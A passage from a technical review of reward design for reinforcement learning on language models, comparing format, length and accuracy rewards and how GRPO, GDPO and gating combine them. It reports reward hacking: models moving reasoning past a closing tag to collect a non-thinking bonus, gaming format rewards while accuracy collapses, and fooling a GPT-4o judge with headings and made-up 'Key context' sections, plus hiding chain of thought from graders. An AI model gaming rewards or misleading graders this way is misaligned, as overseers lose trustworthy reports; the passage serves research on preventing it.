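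Another reward covers only the spoken parts. A program joins them and measures the text's probability under a frozen reference model. Correct responses that score above the group average get a bonus, and wrong ones get nothing, so fluency can't compensate for a wrong answer.

These rewards measure different parts of the output, but Du and colleagues add them to the accuracy reward and train with GRPO on the total. Every part therefore receives the same credit, so a fluent spoken part also raises the advantage of the silent thinking.

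InterRS is Qwen2.5-Omni-3B trained on about 12,000 examples of logic and mathematics. It averaged 49.3% on four benchmarks, compared with 51.1% for a version that finished thinking before it spoke and 36.9% for one trained to give a brief spoken derivation. Supervised fine-tuning on interleaved examples reached 47.2%, so reinforcement learning added only 2.1 points.

In a separate test on mathematics, the length score reduced total thinking from 129 to 105 tokens, while accuracy stayed at about 68.6%. The range covering the middle half of segment lengths shrank only from 12 tokens to 11, so the consistency in segment length came mainly from the interleaved format.

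### Reasoning in a response labelled as non-thinking

Some developers train hybrid models, which decide for each question whether to think before answering. To save tokens, they give a correct answer a higher reward if the model didn't think first. A program usually checks the first token to determine whether the model did. The prompt has already opened the thinking part, so if the model immediately writes the closing tag, the program labels the response as non-thinking.

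Labelling a response as non-thinking doesn't stop the model from reasoning in the answer part. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows an example from an earlier model, AutoThink, which closed the thinking part at once, reasoned at length using "Wait" and "Alternatively", and then wrote the closing tag again. This response got the higher reward for a non-thinking answer. After AutoThink's first training stage, its non-thinking responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 10,845 tokens, almost as many as the 11,976 in its thinking responses.

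AutoThink's basic reward encourages this behaviour. A thinking response receives 1 if correct and 0 if wrong, while a non-thinking one receives 2 or −1. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it reasons, its expected reward is $p$ when the response is labelled as thinking and $2p-(1-p)=3p-1$ when it is labelled as non-thinking. Placing the same reasoning after the tag therefore increases the expected reward whenever $p$ is above one half. At 80% accuracy, the increase is from 0.8 to 1.4.

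A maximum length for non-thinking responses can discourage this, but one limit doesn't suit all questions. A full chain of thought on an easy question may be shorter than a direct solution to a hard one. TNT, a method from Gan and colleagues, sets a limit for each question based on the model's own thinking responses. The limit is twice the average length of their answer parts, which normally contain only a clean solution. If those answer parts average 400 tokens, a non-thinking response may have up to 800. When no sampled response to the question uses thinking, the limit is 1,000 tokens.

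| Response | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 1 | 0 |
| Non-thinking, within the limit | 2 | −1 |
| Non-thinking, over the limit | −2 | −2 |

Gan and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 40,000 mathematics problems, with and without the limit. They then measured how often non-thinking responses on three benchmarks contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively".

| Reward | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
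|---|---|---|---|
| Without the limit | 3.9% | 17.9% | 94.2% |
| With the limit | 0% | 7.2% | 5.1% |

Without the limit, non-thinking responses on the training problems also grew much longer, which suggests that the model had moved its reasoning into the answer. Counting particular words can miss reasoning that is phrased differently, but TNT's non-thinking responses were also short, averaging 837 tokens across five benchmarks.

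Average accuracy on these benchmarks rose from 37.0% to 41.0%, while average response length fell from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. Skipping the thinking doesn't explain most of the reduction. On AIME 2024, only 1.7% of TNT's responses were non-thinking, yet the average length fell by almost half. Training cut responses off at 16,000 tokens, which may have taught the model to think more briefly.

A possible weakness of the limit is that the model writes the text that determines it. The reward for a thinking response ignores the length of its answer part, and if answer parts grew longer, the limit would rise. The short non-thinking responses suggest that this had not happened by step 600, the checkpoint Gan and colleagues chose as their final model.

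### Drift towards thinking under an answer-only reward

Reasoning can also spread outside the thinking part even when the reward includes no bonus for the non-thinking label. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, studied Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Users can switch these models to a non-thinking mode, which inserts an empty thinking part into the prompt. The researchers trained the models in this mode with GRPO on mathematics problems, using a reward that depended only on the final answer.

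The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on 90 AIME problems rose from 17% to 43%. All three models also began to write more like they do in thinking mode.

| Measure, before and after training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per response | 2,500 → 4,700 | 3,000 → 6,300 | 2,700 → 7,200 |
| Reflection words per response | 1.2 → 3.3 | 2.1 → 9.5 | 1.3 → 13.0 |
| Responses judged more thinking-like | 50% → 84% | 50% → 86% | 50% → 94% |

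The scores in the last row measure how much more probable a response is under the original model, which was kept fixed, after a thinking prompt than after a non-thinking one. They are compared with the scores of the original model's own non-thinking responses. The trained models still fell well short of full thinking mode, in which responses have 16,000 to 18,000 tokens and the 8-billion-parameter model reaches 74% accuracy.

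Similar wording doesn't prove that the accuracy came from the thinking mode, since the model could have learned new methods that look similar. To test this, Zhu and colleagues changed the 8-billion-parameter model's activations, the numbers its layers pass on. In each layer, they picked eight directions that separate the original model's two modes. As the trained model wrote, they reset its activations along those directions to the original model's values. Accuracy fell from 41.1% to 24.4%, erasing 75% of the gain over the original model's 18.9%. Resetting the eight directions in which activations varied most erased only 22% of the gain. These percentages are rough because each accuracy comes from 180 responses, but the gap between 75% and 22% is large.

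In another test, Zhu and colleagues multiplied the change in the weights instead. When they tripled it, 51% of responses contained a closing think tag, although the prompt had already closed the thinking part. The original model never wrote one in 1,260 non-thinking responses. Accuracy peaked at 72% across the multiples, just below the original model's 74% in thinking mode. Together, the tests support the explanation that training largely reactivated existing abilities, at least in the largest model.

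Zhu and colleagues suggest that GRPO's advantages are the cause. They sampled 20 non-thinking responses to each of 256 questions from the original model and split them into groups of five. In groups with both correct and wrong responses, the correct ones ranked on average 3 percentile points higher for resemblance to thinking. Training therefore slightly favours responses that resemble thinking.

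A single update computed from these responses moved the activations 0.75% of the way towards thinking mode. Shuffling the advantages within each group made the update move the activations slightly the other way. The shuffled update used the same responses, so their length alone doesn't explain the shift. The shift is small, but it recurs throughout training.

The models did answer more questions correctly, so this drift doesn't count as hacking the accuracy reward. But it defeats the purpose of a non-thinking mode for users who chose it to get short replies. It also suggests a risk for rewards that shorten only the thinking part, like the length reward in *SCA*. If reasoning helps, the model could move it into the answer part, where the reward doesn't penalize length. Neither study tested this.

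### Grading the content of the thinking part

Some rewards, such as DeepSeek's language-consistency reward and the step penalties in *CAPO*, depend on what the thinking part contains. Grading this content may make the reasoning more readable and its steps sounder, but it may also make the reasoning a less reliable record of what the model does.

OpenAI's stated practice is to keep graders from seeing a model's chain of thought. On 28 September 2026, the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, initial guidelines for the evidence developers should assemble before continuing a large reinforcement learning run. One guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, according to The Indian Express in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. However, graders did see the chain of thought in some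 of the training of OpenAI's recent models, as Redwood Research notes in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

A program can hide the reasoning from the grader by deleting everything up to the closing tag. But if the whole response shares one advantage, a high grade for a polite answer still makes the hidden reasoning before it more likely. A mask can restrict that grade to the answer tokens, although training on them still changes weights that the thinking part also uses. Deleting the thinking part also fails to hide the reasoning if the model reasons after the closing tag. In AutoThink's non-thinking responses, a grader that saw only the text after the first closing tag would have read almost all of the reasoning.

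## Combining the rewards into one training signal

A response may receive separate rewards for its answer, layout and length, but the policy update requires a single advantage for each token. Most recipes add the rewards in a weighted sum, which GRPO then normalises. Others use a gate, which gives one reward only if the response meets a condition, usually that its answer is correct.

### The four responses under four rules

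Let $a$ be 1 for a correct answer and $f$ be 1 for a tagged response, with both 0 otherwise. The table shows how much the choice affects the advantages of the four responses to 12 × 15 + 7 after group normalisation.

| Rule | Total reward | Correct, tagged | Correct, untagged | Wrong, tagged | Wrong, untagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sum | $a+f$ | +1.41 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| Small format weight | $a+0.1f$ | +1.09 | +0.90 | −0.90 | −1.09 |
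| Format pays only if the answer is correct | $a+af$ | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Accuracy pays only if the format is right | $af$ | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With equal weights, the correct, untagged response and the wrong, tagged one again get the same total reward. Any format weight below 1 gives the correct response a higher total. At a weight of 0.1, the tags change a response's advantage by 0.20, compared with 1.99 for correctness.

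When only correct answers can earn the format reward, tags don't raise a wrong response's reward, and the correct, untagged response still scores above average. The last rule multiplies the format and correctness rewards, so a response must meet both conditions to earn any reward. Reading the answer only from inside the tags has the same effect.

If the last rule also gives a point for the tags themselves, the total becomes $f+af$. The advantage of the correct, untagged response then drops to −0.90, and that of the wrong, tagged one rises to +0.30. Zeng and colleagues' penalty of −1 for a missing box produced the same advantages earlier, so it is in effect a gate on accuracy.

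### How a small weight grows

If all four answers are wrong and two responses have tags, a format weight of 0.1 gives totals of 0.1, 0.1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.05, so the tagged responses get an advantage of +1 and the untagged ones −1. Tags change the advantage by 2.00, ten times as much as in the mixed group. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. The same cancellation made Wang's household agents pursue predictions instead of tasks.

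The general case follows from the definition of the advantage. Let $w_k$ be the weight of reward $k$, $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation within the group, and $z_{i,k}$ the value that response $i$ would get if the algorithm normalised that reward alone. The weighted reward differs from its mean by $w_k\sigma_k z_{i,k}$, so GRPO's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,\sigma_k\,z_{i,k}}{\sigma_{\text{total}}}.$$

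A reward's influence depends on its weight multiplied by its standard deviation across the responses in a group. If a fraction $p$ of the responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. That is 0.5 when half the responses succeed, 0.24 when one in 16 does, and zero when all or none do. The weights match the rewards' relative influence only if the rewards have equal standard deviations.

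This works against accuracy on hard questions. If a model solves a question 5% of the time, 44% of its groups of 16 responses contain no correct answer. In those groups, any variation in layout determines the whole update. Layout and length also determine the update when every answer in a group is correct, but this is usually what the designer wants.

Either of Wang's remedies also works here. The first drops the groups without a correct answer, and the second leaves out the division, which would reduce the advantages in the example to ±0.05. Gating the format reward works too, because every total in a failed group is then zero.

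### Normalising each reward before adding

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose changing the order of the operations. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization, normalises each reward within the group before it adds them:

$$A_i=\sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,k},\dots,r_{G,k})}.$$

It then normalises these sums over the whole batch of questions:

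$$\hat A_i=\frac{A_i-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The batch step stops the advantages from growing as designers add more rewards. Without it, some of the researchers' runs failed to converge.

Liu and colleagues give a basic example with two responses and two rewards, each 0 or 1. If one response earns nothing and the other earns one reward, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (dividing by $G-1$ in the standard deviation). If the better response earns both rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages, whereas GDPO gives −1.41 and +1.41. They argue that satisfying two conditions should produce a stronger signal than satisfying one.

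They also claim that GDPO can find a signal when all the totals are equal, but it finds none in their example. Two correct responses lack tags and one wrong response has them, so every total is 1 and GRPO's advantages are all zero. GDPO's advantages are also zero, because the normalised accuracy and format rewards are nonzero but exact opposites, and they cancel when added with equal weights.

GDPO also leaves the tie among the four responses. Normalising each reward separately gives +1, +1, −1 and −1 for accuracy and +1, −1, +1 and −1 for layout. The sums are 2, 0, 0 and −2, and the batch step only rescales them. GDPO cannot change the ordering here because the two rewards have the same spread.

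It makes a large difference when the rewards' spreads differ. The table's example is a group of 16 responses, with one correct response without tags, eight wrong responses with tags, and seven wrong responses without tags. The table uses equal weights, divides by $G$ in the standard deviations, and leaves out the batch step.

| Response | Number | Total reward | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
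| Correct, untagged | 1 | 1 | +0.88 | +2.87 |
| Wrong, tagged | 8 | 1 | +0.88 | +0.74 |
| Wrong, untagged | 7 | 0 | −1.13 | −1.26 |

GRPO reinforces the one correct response no more than each of the eight wrong ones. GDPO reinforces it almost four times as much, because correct answers are rare in this group. GDPO would favour layout in the same way if only one response had tags, so it emphasises rare successes whether or not they matter most.

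GDPO also preserves small weights because it applies them after normalising. When every answer in a group is wrong and the format weight is 0.1, tags contribute ±0.1 rather than ±1 before the batch step. The batch step would restore the larger values only if the model failed almost every question in the batch.

### Results on tool use, mathematics and code

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 instruct models on 4,000 examples that required calls to external tools, with four responses per question. The format reward was 0 or 1, and the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and parameter values matched a reference. The table gives average results over five runs on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool calls.

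| Model | Training | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| 1.5B | GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| 1.5B | GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| 1.5B | GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3B | None | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| 3B | GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| 3B | GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO beat GRPO by 2.6 points in accuracy on the smaller model and by 1.7 on the larger. Most surprisingly, the model completely failed to learn the format when the researchers left out the division by the standard deviation, which they attribute to unstable training. Another possible reason is that the model needed the division to strengthen the format reward in groups where correctness hardly varies. In contrast, leaving out the division prevented a collapse in Wang's agents, whose small reward did not help them complete tasks. Whether amplifying a minor reward does harm depends on what the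 model still has to learn from it.

In mathematics, the two rewards conflicted. One gave 1 for a correct answer, and the other gave 1 for any response of at most 4,000 tokens, right or wrong. The researchers trained three reasoning models on 40,000 competition problems for 500 steps. The next table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 and, in brackets, the share of responses over the limit.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
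|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

Training with either method lowered all three models' AIME accuracy and made their responses much shorter. Models trained with GDPO lost less accuracy and exceeded the limit less often than those trained with GRPO. Averaged over the paper's five mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 3.2 points higher with GDPO than with GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but only 0.6 and 0.3 points higher for the other two.

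The smallest model's training curves show the conflict. Under both methods, the model earned nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its accuracy fell. Accuracy then recovered more with GDPO than with GRPO. With GRPO, accuracy began to fall again after about 400 steps, and the longest response in each batch grew sharply. GDPO may have controlled these outliers better because it normalises the length reward separately, which makes a rare violation stand out strongly.

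For programming, the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model with a reward for the share of tests passed and a length reward given only when all tests passed. GDPO raised the share of tests passed by 1.1 to 3.3 points over GRPO on four benchmarks, with responses of similar length. When the researchers added a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were too long.

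The new reward also lowered GDPO's own pass rates by 0.2 to 3.3 points. Code that runs but computes the wrong result earns this reward in full, because the reward doesn't depend on passing the tests. Better normalisation doesn't remove the incentive to write such code.

### Lower weights or a gate

A designer who cares more about accuracy than length can lower the length reward's weight or give it only for correct answers. Liu and colleagues compared these options on the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. They kept the accuracy weight at 1 and tried length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25.

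Lowering the weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME responses over the limit by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share clearly rose only at a weight of 0.25. The researchers conclude that a model will optimize for a reward that is much easier to earn unless that reward's weight is very small.

A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose a model solves a hard problem 50% of the time with long reasoning and 20% of the time within the limit. With a length weight $w$, a short response earns $0.2+w$ on average and a long one earns 0.5, so the short response is better whenever $w$ exceeds 0.3. Of the weights 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, only 0.25 favours the long response.

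If only correct answers earn the length reward, the short response averages $0.2(1+w)$, which is at most 0.4 for these weights, so long reasoning remains the better choice. On an easier problem, where long responses succeed 90% of the time and short ones 80%, a short response averages 1.6 at $w=1$ and a long one still averages 0.9. The gate therefore encourages short responses unless longer reasoning improves accuracy substantially.

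The measured results fit this account. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model with a length weight of 1.

| Length reward | Training | AIME accuracy | AIME responses over the limit | Average accuracy, five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| For any response | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| For any response | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| For correct responses | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
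| For correct responses | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

GDPO with the gate was the only combination that beat the untrained model on AIME, and it still brought most responses under the limit. With GRPO, the gate raised AIME accuracy but not the average over the five benchmarks. The gate also made the effect of changing the weight more predictable. With the gate, lowering the weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long responses.

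Weights are sometimes more effective than this. *When Rewards Disagree* varied them for Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, which had to find the part of a video that matches a description. The score is the percentage of predicted time spans that overlap the correct span for at least half of the total time the two spans cover.

| Format, task and length weights | Score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 0 | 42.1 | 1,180 |
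| 1, 2, 1 | 42.9 | 931 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 40.6 | 846 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 37.8 | 468 |

The length weight considerably affected both accuracy and length in these runs, even though they used ordinary GRPO. The gradual slope of this length reward may make the trade-off smoother. The row with equal weights also changes the balance between the format and task rewards, so the differences do not come from the length weight alone.

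The same experiment provides an independent test of GDPO. With equal weights and groups of 16, GDPO scored 41.6 using 770 tokens, while GRPO scored 40.6 using 846 tokens. Doubling the task weight under GRPO raised its score to 42.9 but increased its token use to 931. GDPO therefore had a modest advantage at equal weights, but choosing better weights improved accuracy more.

*When Rewards Disagree* proposes Group-Relative Advantage Balancing (GRAB), which chooses new reward weights for every group of responses. It normalises each reward, then finds the weighted average that varies least between responses. This gives more weight to a reward that tends to fall when the others rise. GRAB then subtracts the mean from each original reward, applies the weights, and normalises the total. It scored 43.4 with 579 tokens, matching the score of the best fixed weights with much shorter responses.

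In groups where all three rewards varied, GRAB gave average weights of 0.46 to length, 0.39 to the task and 0.15 to format. Length got the largest weight because it conflicted with the other rewards, not because anyone had judged it most important. When only two rewards vary, GRAB always weights them equally, so it would not break the tie among the four responses either.

### When one reward drowns out another

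The formula for a reward's influence predicts that when rewards on different scales are added, the one that varies less will have little effect. Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Two is better than one* by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics questions without reference answers. One reward measured how many of seven responses agreed on the final answer, with a small bonus for putting it in a box. The other, called self-certainty, measured how confidently the model predicted its own tokens.

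The self-certainty and agreement rewards had equal weights, but self-certainty varied much more. When the researchers added the rewards before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty with respect to the token log-probabilities was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. When they normalised each reward first, the two gradients were of similar size.

| Order of operations | Best GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K accuracy at step 280 |
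|---|---|---|
| Add, then normalise | 69.4% | 46.5% |
| Normalise, then add | 73.0% | 67.2% |

The two runs differed only in how the rewards were normalised, so the comparison supports separate normalisation more directly than most comparisons do. However, each setting was run only once, and neither reward checked whether an answer was correct.

Balancing two flawed rewards doesn't remove their flaws. Both runs in the table included an extra penalty that limited updates to the 2% of tokens most responsible for the model's growing certainty. In a run without that penalty, GSM8K accuracy collapsed from 56.6% to 1.1% between steps 240 and 260, despite separate normalisation. Training on agreement alone had failed earlier, between steps 120 and 140, when the model learned to give matching but wrong answers. Joarder and colleagues found that the combination lasted longer than either reward alone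 because each limited a weakness of the other.

An easy reward can also dominate because the model can earn it without doing the task. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a typical case in which the format reward climbs to its maximum while accuracy stays at zero. The case is an illustration without measurements, but group normalisation would produce this result if the model solved no problems and the format of its responses still varied.

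Verma gives measurements for a search agent that answered questions by looking up passages. The agent's reward was a score for the answer plus a reward for using the retrieved text, minus penalties for too many searches, repeated searches and malformed requests. The answer score was F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and the reference.

By step 1,000, the training score had risen to about 0.50, and about 88% of answers appeared to rest on the retrieved text. But the share of held-out questions answered exactly right had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%. At step 1,302, training collapsed as responses grew too long and were cut off. Verma doubled the maximum length, but training collapsed again at step 1,416. He concluded that summing the rewards was the cause, because the agent could earn points for good habits without answering correctly, and that different weights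 would only change how it did so.

His remedy was a gradual gate. If $F$ is the F1 score and $B$ the combined rewards and penalties for behaviour, the total is

$$R=F+F\,\sigma(F)\,B,\qquad \sigma(F)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F}}.$$

The factor $F\sigma(F)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at an F1 score of 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. A partly correct answer therefore earns some credit for its behaviour, which an all-or-nothing gate would not give. Verma reports that the reward hacking stopped.

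The gate also switches off the penalties. A completely wrong answer scores 0 whether the agent made one search or twenty repeated ones. Leaving the penalties outside the gate would avoid this, but normalisation would then amplify them on questions the agent cannot answer.

Verma is less positive about separate normalisation. The title of his chapter on the method is "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed".

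### The price of a gate

If the format reward counts only when the model succeeds at the task, a model that still fails gets no training signal about layout, however closely its responses follow the template.

One correct response in a group is not enough to restore the training signal for the tags. If only one response in a group of 16 earns a reward above zero, its advantage is +3.87 whether it earned 1 point without tags or 2 points with them. To learn that the tags earn a reward, the model needs a group that contains both a tagged and an untagged correct response.

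Groups that contain correct responses both with and without the tags are rare on hard tasks. Suppose a model uses the tags in half its responses, regardless of whether it is right. If it solves 2% of attempts, about 2% of its groups of 16 contain both kinds of correct response, compared with about 98% if it solves half. With a format reward that didn't depend on correctness, the model would learn the layout from almost every group in either case.

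The opposite gate rewards accuracy only when the response is in the right format. A model that rarely produces that format, such as Llama-3.1-8B in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, therefore gets almost no signal about whether its answers are correct.

Verma recommends three ways to prepare a model for a correctness gate: supervised fine-tuning on examples, partial credit for incomplete answers, or a curriculum that starts with easier questions. Partial credit suits his search agent better than it suits mathematics, because the agent's answers can overlap with the reference answer, while a numerical answer is usually either right or wrong.

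Another compromise would be to leave the format reward ungated and give it a small weight after separate normalisation. The model would then still learn the layout from groups of wrong answers, but at a weight of 0.1 that signal would be a tenth as strong. Liu and colleagues did not test this for layout, and their results for length show that even a weight of 0.5 can be too large when the reward is easy to earn and conflicts with accuracy. Tags conflict with accuracy much less than a length limit does, because a model that knows the layout can add them to any answer.

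## Whether rewarded structure tracks answer quality

Gating rewards on correctness requires a reference answer for every training question. Some researchers have instead removed the accuracy reward and trained models on layout and length alone. Their experiments suggest how much accuracy a model can gain from structure, and when its structure improves while its answers get worse.

### Training without reference answers

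In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained base models with GRPO on 17,000 mathematics problems without checking any answers. Their format reward is 1 if the response contains a `\boxed{}` with a valid mathematical expression inside, even if the answer is wrong, and 0 otherwise.

A second reward depends on length. If $x$ is the length of the response as a share of the maximum, the reward is

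$$R_{\text{length}}=\begin{cases}1-(1-2x)^2 & x\le \tfrac12\\[2pt] 1-2(2x-1)^2 & x>\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

The length reward rises from 0 to 1 at half the maximum length, then falls to −1 at the maximum. A response with a valid box gets the sum of the two rewards, and one without a valid box gets at most 0. So any response of half the maximum length gets the full 2 points if its box contains any valid expression.

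The table gives average accuracy in percent on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023.

| Base model | Before training | Accuracy reward | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
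| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

Xin and colleagues report that the format and length rewards together achieved more than 90% of the accuracy reward's performance on every model. That figure is based on final scores, which include what each model could already do before training. The two rewards together produced 78% of the accuracy reward's improvement on the 72-billion-parameter model and 85% on OctoThinker. The format reward alone produced 91% of the improvement on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but only 44% on Mathstral.

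On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the format and length reward scored 3.8 points higher than the accuracy reward, but more than half of that lead comes from two additional correct answers on AIME. Some of the benchmarks may also have been in the Qwen2.5 models' pretraining data. On three sets that were probably uncontaminated, the average score was 5.2% before training, 16.3% with the accuracy reward and 18.8% with the format and length reward, so contamination doesn't explain the whole gain.

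About 85% of the improvement came in the first 15 training steps, when the format reward did as well as the accuracy reward. The format-only run then levelled off. Responses became shorter under all the rewards until about step 30. With the length reward, they then grew by 14% by step 100, while accuracy rose further.

Much of the early gain in accuracy may come from giving the answer in a readable form. In a separate test on MATH-500, the format reward raised the share of responses with a valid format from 87.3% to 96.3% and accuracy from 61.7% to 70.1%. If only responses in a valid format can count as correct, accuracy among valid responses rose only from 71% to 73%, and the additional valid responses account for about three quarters of the gain. With the accuracy reward, accuracy among valid responses rose to 78%, so checking the answers did improve the model's boxed answers.

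Xin and colleagues conclude that training activated knowledge the model already had. When they sampled 64 responses to each problem, the untrained model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 at least once, and the trained models 94.0% to 94.4%. Tang and colleagues found a less clear pattern in Ring-Zero. The share of problems solved at least once in 1,024 samples rose early in training and then levelled off, while accuracy on a single attempt kept rising. Rewards for structure alone are more likely to work on problems the model can already solve sometimes, and Xin and colleagues expect little from such rewards on a weak base model.

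### When format rises and accuracy collapses

A small, informal experiment had the opposite result. It trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct for 100 steps on 100 GSM8K problems, with a prompt to put the final answer in answer tags. The table compares three rewards. Accuracy is the share of responses whose last number was the correct answer.

| Reward | Correct format, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
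|---|---|---|
| Format only | 0.438 → 1.000 | 0.228 → 0.025 |
| Correct number anywhere in the response | 0.390 → 0.062 | 0.258 → 0.335 |
| 70% correct number, 30% format | 0.390 → 0.838 | 0.258 → 0.325 |

With the format reward alone, accuracy had already fallen to 6.0% by step 20. The combined reward prevented this drop and improved both measures. Each setting had only one run and 50 evaluation problems, but a drop from 23% to 2.5% is too large to attribute to sampling noise.

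The lack of a length reward doesn't explain why this model collapsed while Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. Xin and colleagues' format-only runs also had no length reward, and accuracy rose in all of them.

The starting models are a more likely cause. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already used a valid format in 87% of its responses. If that rate were the same for every question, a third of its groups of eight responses would contain only valid responses, and the format reward would have no effect on them. At the small model's rate of 44%, almost every group would contain both valid and invalid responses, so the format reward would have much more influence.

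The two models' invalid responses also differed. Early in training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote one boxed answer after another, so rewarding valid responses also favoured those that stopped properly. The small model was limited to 512 tokens, so a long derivation could be cut off before the answer tags. Its safest way to earn the format reward may have been to skip the derivation and put any number in the tags. This explanation is speculative, but the video model behaved similarly when it guessed immediately to avoid a format error.

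The answer extractor could have exaggerated the fall. It takes the last number in a response, which agreed well with a model judge on 500 responses from the untrained model, but this rule could have failed once training changed the model's style. It probably didn't fail badly here, since a response that ends with a number in answer tags is easy to parse.

### A judge misled by headings

If a language model grades the answers, structure can also raise the accuracy reward. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case that came up by accident in a comparison of 16 training runs. One run trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. GPT-4o compared each response with the reference answer and gave 1 point if it judged the response correct.

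At around step 400, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions it had not trained on, began to climb from about 5% to about 95%. A separate check on 150 questions at the end of training gave a lower figure, but it showed the same problem. GPT-4o judged 31.3% of the responses correct, while only 6.7% of all responses contained the reference answer or its main words. Of the responses judged correct, 85% did not contain it. (The post's summary gives 6.7% as a share of the "correct" responses, but its table gives it as a share of all responses.)

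The model had learned to use headings, bold text, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context", and it often made up the content of those sections. On HotpotQA, 59% of its responses had headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. Five repeated gradings of the same SimpleQA responses differed by only about 2 points, so random errors by the judge were not the cause.

To test the effect of style, Su asked GPT-4o to add headings and bullet points to existing responses without changing their answers, then graded them again. The untrained model's score on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The model that had learned the style went from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA, but from 50.7% down to 46.7% on HotpotQA. GPT-4o knows many of the facts being tested and may have corrected some answers while reformatting them. Checking the reformatted responses for the reference answer would have separated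 any such corrections from the judge's bias.

Su later switched to a short prompt that shows the judge only the question, the reference answer and the predicted answer, and asks for one word. The problem did not recur in many later runs. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the new judge is safe, because the earlier judge had failed in only one run out of 16.

### Structure that nobody rewarded

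Models can also learn structure from their training text, without being rewarded for it. Yeo and colleagues compared two sources of long chains of thought. They built the first kind by prompting a model through a fixed set of actions: clarify the problem, break it down, write a solution step, reflect and answer. A stronger model, o1-mini, wrote the reflections. The second kind came from QwQ-32B-Preview, which had already learned to reason at length and whose patterns they call "emergent".

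They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 200,000 examples of one kind or the other, then applied the same reinforcement learning to both versions.

| Reasoning patterns | Training | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | TheoremQA | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constructed | Fine-tuning | 48.2 | 2.9 | 21.0 | 18.1 |
| Constructed | Then reinforcement learning | 52.4 | 2.7 | 21.0 | 19.2 |
| Emergent | Fine-tuning | 54.1 | 3.5 | 21.8 | 32.0 |
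| Emergent | Then reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 4.0 | 25.2 | 34.6 |

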